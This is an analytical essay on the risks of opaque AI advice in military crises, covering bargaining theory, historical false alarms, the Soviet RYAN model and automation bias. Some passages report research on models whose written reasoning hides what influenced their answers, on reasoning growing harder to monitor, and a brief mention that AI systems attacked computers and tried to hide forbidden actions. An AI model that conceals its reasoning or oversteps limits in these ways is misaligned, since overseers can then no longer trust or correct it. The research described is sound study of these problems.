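Fearon argues that a lack of information can't explain such a disagreement by itself, because the two governments could talk. But each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking London directly what it would do, and Britain's foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that a stronger warning was needed.

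A government can make its warnings believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this makes war more likely. In Fearon's account, rational leaders may run a real risk of a war they don't want.

The other obstacle is commitment. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not bind itself not to exploit that power later. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war alone, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He also doubts that the advantage of striking first was decisive. In his model, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which in the example means more than 40 percentage points. European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before July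 1914, and they worried about first strikes only late in the crisis.

Fearon's theory allows for an AI that distorts what leaders think they know, though mostly outside its strictly rational version. He assumes that fully rational people with the same information reach the same estimate. If two governments study the same forces and disagree because the problem is too complicated, he calls this bounded rationality, and he suggests that it may cause more disagreements about military strength than secret information does.

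A faulty strategic AI would belong in that category. If two evenly matched states each had a system that put that state's chance of victory at 75 per cent, each would expect $55 from a war, and no peaceful settlement would satisfy both. A perfectly rational leader would allow for the system's errors, so the war would also require a leader who trusts the system too much or can't tell how wrong it might be.

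Opacity could also worsen the problem of private information. Fearon explains why a government might refuse to reveal how it would respond to a threat. A leader who relies on an opaque AI system may be unable to reveal this, because even the leader doesn't know what the system will recommend. Other states would then have less reason to rely on the leader's promise of restraint, even if it was sincere.

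AI might also correct a human failing. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning after seeing an opponent stand firm. A well-designed system could do this routinely.

### Three false alarms

On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an electronic failure at North American air defence headquarters made it seem for four minutes that the United States might be under nuclear attack. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* reproduces a newspaper report that bombers carrying hydrogen bombs rushed to their runways. The head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, suspected a fault in the warning system and did not alert the president.

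A more convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, displayed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Officers checked directly with the warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. They took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and fighters took off during that time. Data from a training exercise, designed to look like a real attack, had entered the live warning system.

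Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a computer processing satellite data reported an American missile launch. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* describes what he did. The screen showed the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov knew the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier, and he reported a false alarm. The computer then indicated more launches, five in all. Technicians could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes, and Petrov thought it senseless to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He again reported a false alarm, and the duty officer passed it on without asking for an explanation. In later interviews, Petrov said he decided within minutes but waited 23 minutes to be sure he was right. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

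Petrov and the officers at NORAD did not have to understand the software because they could compare its output with evidence that had not passed through it. This worked because a missile is a physical object that a second sensor can detect. In the 2018 scenario, EARS warned that a rival "might be considering" a strike, which no radar can confirm. A strategic AI that combines every available source also leaves its users fewer independent sources to check it against.

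These cases also show that a warning system's bad reputation can be useful, because it gives officers a reason to question an alarm. Petrov doubted the computer because he knew it had faults. An officer would have less reason to doubt a system that had been right for years. None of the three alarms led to war, which is somewhat reassuring, but three cases are too few to show how often the checks would fail, particularly in a worse crisis.

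### RYAN's measure of danger

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a programme that came closer to strategic AI. RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was supposed to detect American preparations for a first strike. Officers abroad looked for signs such as lights on late in government offices. In Moscow, a computer model estimated the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States.

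The main public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in February 1990 and the US government declassified in 2015. According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. It rated Soviet power on an index where American power was always 100. The designers believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 for a margin of safety. The figure had reportedly fallen to 45 by 1984. They would consider the country dangerously inferior below 40, and the review repeats a claim that Soviet leaders would then have attacked first within weeks.

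KGB staff could correct a wrong figure for steel production, but no sensor could show whether an index of 40 was really the point of danger. The index used Soviet weakness as a sign that America would attack, so a failing economy could push it closer to the danger level even if nobody in Washington had changed any plans. Officers abroad might have provided an independent check, but Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

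Soviet leaders had years to question the model, compared with the few minutes available to Petrov. More time would not have helped much unless somebody was willing to challenge the model's assumptions. People had chosen its weights and could read them, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is. But a Politburo member who received only the result was not much better off than one given a neural network's output.

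Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The 1990 review took Soviet fears seriously, especially during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYAN was far from operational by then and that Eastern bloc observers followed the exercise calmly. The review dates the computer model to 1979, so both accounts could be partly right if the model was running before the wider network of observers was ready. But much of the evidence about the model comes from intelligence sources that the review does not disclose, and it is weak evidence that the index influenced any decision. RYAN shows that a government was prepared to build such a system, but not that the system nearly caused a war.

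### Could people always explain their mistakes?

Price and colleagues contrast opaque AI with human misjudgement, whose basis "was always knowable" because investigators could ask the person responsible. They concede that the causes of past miscalculations were often lost in the confusion of war, so their claim is about what an investigator could learn in principle. The First World War is a good test of that claim because investigators had plenty of witnesses and documents.

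Arguments about the origins of the First World War began before the fighting ended. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes how a Swedish newspaper in 1918 published documents by Prince Lichnowsky, Germany's ambassador in London during the 1914 crisis. Governments later released huge collections of documents, often selected to make a rival look guilty. In 1929 the historian Bernadotte Schmitt reviewed four books on the war's origins and found it "somewhat melancholy" that four fair-minded authors with the same materials could not agree even on the facts. Robert Jervis quotes Schmitt in the introduction to the 2017 forum and is confident that this will always be true.

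Asking Bethmann, the German chancellor, did not settle why war broke out in 1914. His assistant, Kurt Riezler, kept a diary that became an important source for the chancellor's thinking, but historians have argued over whether Riezler rewrote the entries for July 1914. Even if Bethmann had been completely honest, he could have explained only his own choices, and the war also depended on decisions in Vienna, St Petersburg, Paris and London. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identified make war possible without determining whether a particular crisis ends in one. If so, the outcome of a crisis is a matter of chance, and there may be no complete explanation of why this one ended in war.

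The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 have much clearer explanations than the First World War does, because engineers could trace the first to exercise data and the second to reflected sunlight. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 is less clear. He is famous for thinking that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but he had already reported a false alarm when the screen showed only one, and the World Economic Forum's account attributes that first judgement to his gut.

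The claim that human mistakes were always knowable is therefore false. It is more defensible to say that people leave letters, minutes and memories that investigators can compare, whereas an AI may leave a recommendation and no usable record of the reasons for it. But if investigators kept the system and its data, they could run the same decision again with one fact changed and see whether the advice changed, which nobody could do with Bethmann.

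## Why is a strategic AI's reasoning hard to explain?

The designers of a strategic AI built on a neural network write the program that trains it, but not the rules it follows. In an ordinary computer program, people write the rules. If a warning system raises an alarm whenever it counts more than five missiles, an engineer can find the line of code that contains the number five and check whether that number is right. A neural network has no such line. The AI company Anthropic makes the Claude language models and studies how they work, yet its research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

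### Weights instead of rules

A neural network does an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. It converts its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the totals to the next layer of units, or neurons, which do the same. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability or the next word of a sentence. The weights start out random. A training program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples the outputs are good, but training leaves no record of what any weight is for.

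*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model, has 1.6 trillion weights. Anyone can download them, but a person who read one per second would need about 50,000 years and would learn almost nothing, because a weight has no meaning apart from the others.

An analyst usually can't look up the neuron for "mobilisation", because networks tend to represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, and one neuron can belong to the patterns for several unrelated concepts. The startup Goodfire argues that researchers have exaggerated this problem and that single neurons are "already clean". In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) summarises the evidence: removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction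 error by only 2.9 per cent, and most neurons seemed to have a single role. The critic finds the work impressive but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Even if it does, an analyst would still have to work out how thousands of clean neurons combined to produce one recommendation.

Some systems also learn without human examples, as Price and colleagues illustrate with the board game Go. Google's AlphaGo, which had studied human play, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed that version in only three days without ever having seen a human game. It learned by self-play, in which the program plays against itself and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Since no one taught it these strategies, there is no teacher who can explain them. The fictional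 EARS learned mainly by self-play.

Research on AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess, suggests that such strategies can still be understood. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found many familiar human concepts inside the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts that seemed new to human chess. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts and got better at solving positions that used them. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the researchers could test whether a grandmaster had learned something true. A military system that plays against itself learns to win a simulated war, so an explanation of its strategy would apply to a real war only to the extent that the simulation was accurate.

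### Asking which inputs mattered

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. The fastest methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. Actually changing the input and running the system again is slower but more reliable.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the slower approach. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, reporting that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. A typical investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars.

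This is good evidence about what caused an answer, and nobody had to understand the network to get it. But it doesn't show how the network used the names, and the method works only if somebody thinks of the right change to test.

### Asking the system afterwards

A leader would naturally ask the system to explain itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, after observing how it added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did a calculation. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the table.

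Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has special access to its own workings. They trained one model to predict how changes to its input would alter its answers, then trained a second model on the same information to make the same predictions about the first. The second model predicted just as well. Other researchers have found signs of such access in narrower tests, so the question is still open. But for now, a leader should treat a system's account of itself much like the opinion of a well-informed observer.

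### Does the written reasoning show what determined the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text can look like a good staff paper, with evidence, objections and a conclusion. Barez and colleagues call it faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it doesn't record every calculation. Researchers often assume that a chain of thought is faithful. In a sample of 1,000 papers on the technique, 217 relied on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked.

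To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggestion such as "the answer is C" in the text. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent.

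Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged it in 39.7 per cent of cases and the best in 89.9 per cent. A model's size mattered less than who had trained it and how. Using a keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A leader who received only the final answer would therefore miss many influences that an officer with the full reasoning could see.

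These figures depend partly on how researchers judge each case. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

A strategic AI would get most of its information through data feeds, and few people would type hints into its questions. The experiment by Gema and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The information was either in the user's message or fetched by a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. When a model's answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether its reasoning stated a decision to match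 them.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material. When the researchers instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap between message and tool narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In several of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. A second AI that looked for tailored answers scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one between 71 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Access to the reasoning improved this by two points at most.

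The experiment concerned users' opinions rather than an enemy's intentions, so it applies to strategic AI only by analogy. Still, a system with access to a defence minister's emails could pick up the minister's suspicion of a rival and adjust its assessment to match, much as KGB officers sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for. The system's written reasoning might then cite only satellite images.

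A model's written reasoning seems to be more faithful on difficult problems. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the internal activity of two large models while they wrote. On easy recall questions, the researchers could read the final answer from the network's internals long before it showed in the text, which means much of the text was written for show. On hard science questions that needed several steps, the reasoning looked genuine. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work with a similar finding, that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Judging a rival's intentions from thousands of reports is presumably hard, which is a reason to expect more faithful reasoning. However, a model might also recognise a familiar pattern, such as ships leaving port before an invasion, and settle on an answer at once.

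This advantage may shrink as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words.

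### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its weights and internal activity, without relying on what it writes. They can train a second program to recognise a concept in that activity, or break the activity down into simpler parts and label each one. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes and improves one current technique, which reads out the concepts that a model represents halfway through its computation. In principle, such a tool could show that a system was representing "deception" while it processed a report of a naval exercise, even if its written reasoning never mentioned it.

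An interpretability tool can find a concept inside a model without showing that the concept caused the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator a record of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the input would change that behaviour. Adding any of three interpretability tools did not improve the investigator's performance. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the input and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary English, produced descriptions that included the causal link between them in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where that link existed.

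The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers secretly trained a model to have an odd habit or a hidden goal and asked investigators to find it. A hidden goal stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. A mistaken warning of attack would probably look more like the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, where an ordinary feature of the input misleads the model. Their test excluded tools that alter the network's internals, and those tools might do better.

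Two leading research groups have lowered their ambitions accordingly. Google DeepMind's team has moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and now chooses problems where it can measure practical progress, as Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of how models work to catching bad behaviour and finding its causes. Goodfire's more optimistic research has interested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but it is controversial among other researchers, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* indicates. As of late 2026, nobody can give a complete and verified account of how a large model arrived at a recommendation.

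### An 80 per cent chance of attack

Suppose a strategic AI reports an 80 per cent chance that a rival will attack within 24 hours. The table lists what a leader would need to know to check the figure. The times are rough estimates and assume that staff prepared the tests and set aside the computers before the crisis.

| What the leader needs to know | How to find out | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
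| What the system counts as an "attack" | Read the instructions that staff gave it | Ten minutes |
| What argument it offers | Read the written reasoning, which may omit the real cause | Ten minutes |
| Whether the figure is steady | Ask the same question 30 times | Ten minutes |
| Whether it is reacting to our own alert | Remove the alert from the input and run it again | Ten minutes |
| Which reports raised the figure | Remove reports one by one and run it again | Ten minutes for a few suspects, a day for a thorough search |
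| Whether those reports are true and independent | Ask the agencies that collected them | A day or more |
| How often an attack follows when it reports 80 per cent | Compare past warnings with events | Never, for war between great powers |
| How the network turned the evidence into 80 per cent and not 60 | Reverse-engineer the model | Never, with present methods |

Whether the reports are independent can matter more than anything inside the network. Suppose the chance of an attack was about 6 per cent (odds of 1 to 16) before three new reports arrived, and each report is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by four, which brings them to 64 to 16, or an 80 per cent chance. If all three repeat the same informant, only one should count, and the chance is 20 per cent.

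A neural network may not do this sum explicitly, but it can make the same mistake. An officer who suspected this could delete one of the three reports and run the system again. The figure would barely move if the system had treated the reports as duplicates, but a fall to 50 per cent would show that it had counted the informant more than once. The officer can run this test without understanding the network's weights, but needs to know, or at least guess, that the reports share a source.

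The system's track record would be the best guide to how far to trust it, but a leader can't get one, because no system has issued 15 warnings of war between great powers. Even if one had, and attacks had followed 12 of them, its success rate would be 80 per cent with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The bottom of that range is about 60 per cent, the threshold above which the government in the earlier example did better by striking first. Staff could test the system on past crises instead, but if it was trained on history books, its training data may already include how those crises ended.

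In the scenario by Price and colleagues, the American leaders had 28 minutes before they ordered a show of force, which was enough time for most of the ten-minute checks, while the Chinese leaders had five minutes.

### Reconstructing the advice after a crisis

Investigators would have more time than leaders, but they would depend on records that someone had to keep during the crisis.

Anyone trying to explain the system's reasoning would need every report, sensor reading and instruction exactly as the system received it. Intelligence databases change by the minute, and analysts correct false reports when they discover them, so a copy made the next morning might no longer contain the error that affected the system's reasoning.

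A log would have to preserve everything the system produced, including its searches and full written reasoning. Young's comparison of reasoning texts and final answers suggests that the short summary that reached the leader would not be enough. Investigators would also need the same version of the model, because suppliers update their models and withdraw old ones, and a newer version might give different advice.

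Repeating the run exactly is difficult. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different recommendations. Young set this randomness to zero and fixed the starting point for any random choices that remained, but small differences in how computers order and round their calculations can still sometimes change an answer. If an exact repeat is impossible, investigators can run the system 300 times and count how often it recommends a strike. If it does so in 290 runs, ordinary testing should have exposed the danger beforehand, but if it does so in only three, the leaders received rare bad advice that testing could easily have missed.

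With these records, investigators could change one fact at a time, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and find out which reports the recommendation depended on. AI companies already do related work. Lindsey writes of a "growing need for forensic investigation" after Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and says that these inquiries often depend on finding what in the situation drove the model's decisions. A company investigating its own model has the logs, but after a war each government would have at most its own half of the exchange, and the computers that held it might be military targets.

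### Are human advisers any easier to explain?

Sceptics can object that human reasoning is hard to explain too. Nobody can read a general's reasoning from his brain. An intelligence assessment passes through so many offices before it reaches a president that nobody may remember why "possible" became "likely". People also invent reasons afterwards, often without realising it, and many ministers' memoirs would fail the test of faithfulness that Barez and colleagues set for AI. Petrov attributed his judgement partly to a gut feeling, and historians still argue about what Bethmann was thinking in July 1914.

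This is a strong objection to the idea that opacity is new with AI. But leaders have ways of coping with opaque people that may fail with a machine. A president who has worked with an admiral for years knows that the admiral exaggerates threats at sea, and can allow for it. Even with a stranger, a leader can guess what a tired or ambitious person might overlook. The addition example shows why such guesses are risky with a language model. The model described a familiar human method because it had learned from human writing, but its network was partly doing something else.

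Human advisers also make different mistakes, at least in a government that tolerates disagreement. Ten copies of a model share weights, so their agreement is a much weaker sign that they are right than agreement among ten people who have studied the evidence separately.

Investigators can rerun a strategic AI's decisions, so if a government kept good records, its AI could be easier to investigate after a crisis than the cabinet that took its advice. During the crisis, though, a human adviser's reasoning is probably easier to judge, because the leader already knows the adviser's habits and colleagues in the room can disagree.

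## Would leaders act on machine advice they cannot check?

Price and colleagues believe that competition pushes governments to field strategic AI before they understand it. A simple game shows when that would happen.

Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to field a strategic AI now or wait until they understand it better. A state gains 10 points if it alone has a system and loses 10 if only its rival does. Each poorly understood system also brings a risk of unwanted war, which would hurt both states, so each state loses 6 points for every such system, whoever owns it. The numbers are invented, and each cell of the table lists A's total first.

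| | B waits | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| A fields now | 4, −16 | −12, −12 |

A does better by fielding its system whether B waits (4 rather than 0) or fields its own (−12 rather than −16). B faces the same choice, so both field their systems and end up at −12, although both could have had 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap works only if the advantage is bigger than the risk. If the risk from each system lowered each state's score by 15 points instead of 6, both would do better to wait, whatever the other did. Opacity matters because it hides the risk more than the advantage. A general can see in an exercise that a system plans faster than the staff, but not whether it might one day cause a war. A government could therefore join a race it would have avoided if it had understood its own system.

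Officials often talk as if they were playing a slightly different game. CNN's reporting, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), describes officials who say the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. They seem to care more about not falling behind than about getting ahead. Suppose that having the only system were worth just 3 points, while lacking one still meant losing 10. Each state would then want to match the other's choice to wait or to field a system. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 57 per cent likely to wait too. A would struggle to be that confident, because it can't use satellites to count copies of a program as it can with missile silos.

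Armies also have reasons to adopt AI that have nothing to do with a rival's AI, such as needing fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI system to find targets with 20 people, performing about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Individual analysts also reportedly face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster (TechSpot, *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*).

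### Military use by late 2026

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The strategy covers decision support at every level, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Three million civilian and military personnel are to get leading AI models at every classification level, according to a memo announcing the strategy, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. A month earlier the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

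The 18th Airborne Corps was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people have called it the Pentagon's "everything app". During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider this speed a key reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

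Most of this is not strategic AI. Maven, for example, helps commanders choose targets in a war that has already begun. Kahn and colleagues say military decision-support systems can now help generate possible courses of action, but add that most such systems are still in research and development. At present, AI is more likely to reach a president through an intelligence report that an analyst wrote with a chatbot. Schuler relays CNN's finding that American organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI produces.

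Much less is public about China's army, which calls its goal "intelligentised" warfare. Kahn and colleagues list China, the United States and Russia among the powers experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, Meta's publicly released language model, for military questions and intelligence work. This research shows interest, but it is far less than a system that advises the Chinese leadership. American planners have to guess how much further China has gone, and in either version of the game, a planner who guesses that it has gone far will want to field a system quickly.

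### Do people trust machines too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false warning, or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine has the better record.

Too much trust in automated systems and too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an organisational habit of leaving the automatic settings on. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290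 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military setting, surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they viewed a partly hidden picture for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

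People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Very few participants were experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

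A national leader who has tried a chatbot and sat through a few briefings is probably one of the people who know a little about AI and trust it too much. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include national leaders.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

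| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary table) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagreed | −7 points | +27 points |

The paper's summary table and main text give different switching rates, but in both the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that their military education may have helped.

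A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who has reportedly had extensive training. Switching answers was not necessarily a mistake either, because the advice was sometimes right. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys, which makes the comparison even less certain.

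The experiment offers only weak support for the idea that people defer to machines more than to other people. The young civilians switched after 12.1 per cent of recommendations from an AI and 11.1 per cent of those from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant in the full sample of 9,000, and people switched most often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. But if the effect is only about one percentage point, a leader who follows bad advice from a machine might well have followed the same advice from a human.

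Participants in these experiments also formed their own opinion before they received any advice. A leader usually can't, because no one can judge a rival's intentions from a seven-second look, so the system's assessment may be the first one the leader hears. Automation bias could be much stronger in that situation, though neither experiment tested it.

Some findings suggest that leaders would be cautious. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and few decisions have higher stakes than one about nuclear war. Kahn and colleagues mention studies in which people blamed others more for a harmful action than for an equally harmful failure to act. A leader who expects voters and historians to judge the same way has a reason to do nothing when a machine recommends a strike.

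Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A strategic AI could therefore become more dangerous as it improves, because its users would stop looking for its remaining mistakes. According to other research that Kahn and colleagues describe, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This weakens the argument that opacity is the main problem, since a leader could trust a bad recommendation because it came with a neat explanation.

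### A good warning system can usually be wrong

It is hard to know how much to trust a warning, even for someone who knows the system's exact error rates. Suppose an enemy attacks in 1 of every 1,000 periods when a country is on alert. The country's warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the periods without an attack.

In 100,000 such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 999 of the 99,900 periods without an attack. It would therefore issue 1,098 warnings, of which 99, or about 9 per cent, would be right.

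A president who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily assume that an attack is 99 per cent likely. In the earlier example where neither side had survivable forces, striking first looked better than waiting once the chance of an attack passed 60 per cent. A warning that is right 9 per cent of the time is far below that threshold. To reach it, the system could give a false alarm in no more than about 1 of every 1,500 quiet periods.

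Engineers could at least measure this rate, because quiet periods are common. But to be reasonably sure that it was below 1 in 1,500, they would need about 4,500 quiet periods in a row without a false alarm. If each period lasts a day, that would take more than 12 years. The system would also have to stay the same throughout, and no AI company leaves a model unchanged for that long.

A warning is more credible during a serious crisis. If there was already a 5 per cent chance of attack, the same warning would raise it to about 84 per cent. The leader therefore has to combine the warning with everything else known about the crisis. But an opaque strategic AI that reads diplomatic cables may already have allowed for the crisis in its figure, and a president who doesn't know this could count the same facts twice.

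The calculation also explains how one machine can produce both over-trust and distrust. Its users would receive about ten false warnings for every true one. A new leader who knew only the 99 per cent figure might trust the next warning too much, while a duty officer who had seen ten false alarms might ignore it, and would be right most of the time.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

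The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and was studying intelligence from its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

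The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the vessel. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

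The whole account of the episode comes from CNN's unnamed sources, who did not all confirm the same details. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not answer CNN's questions.

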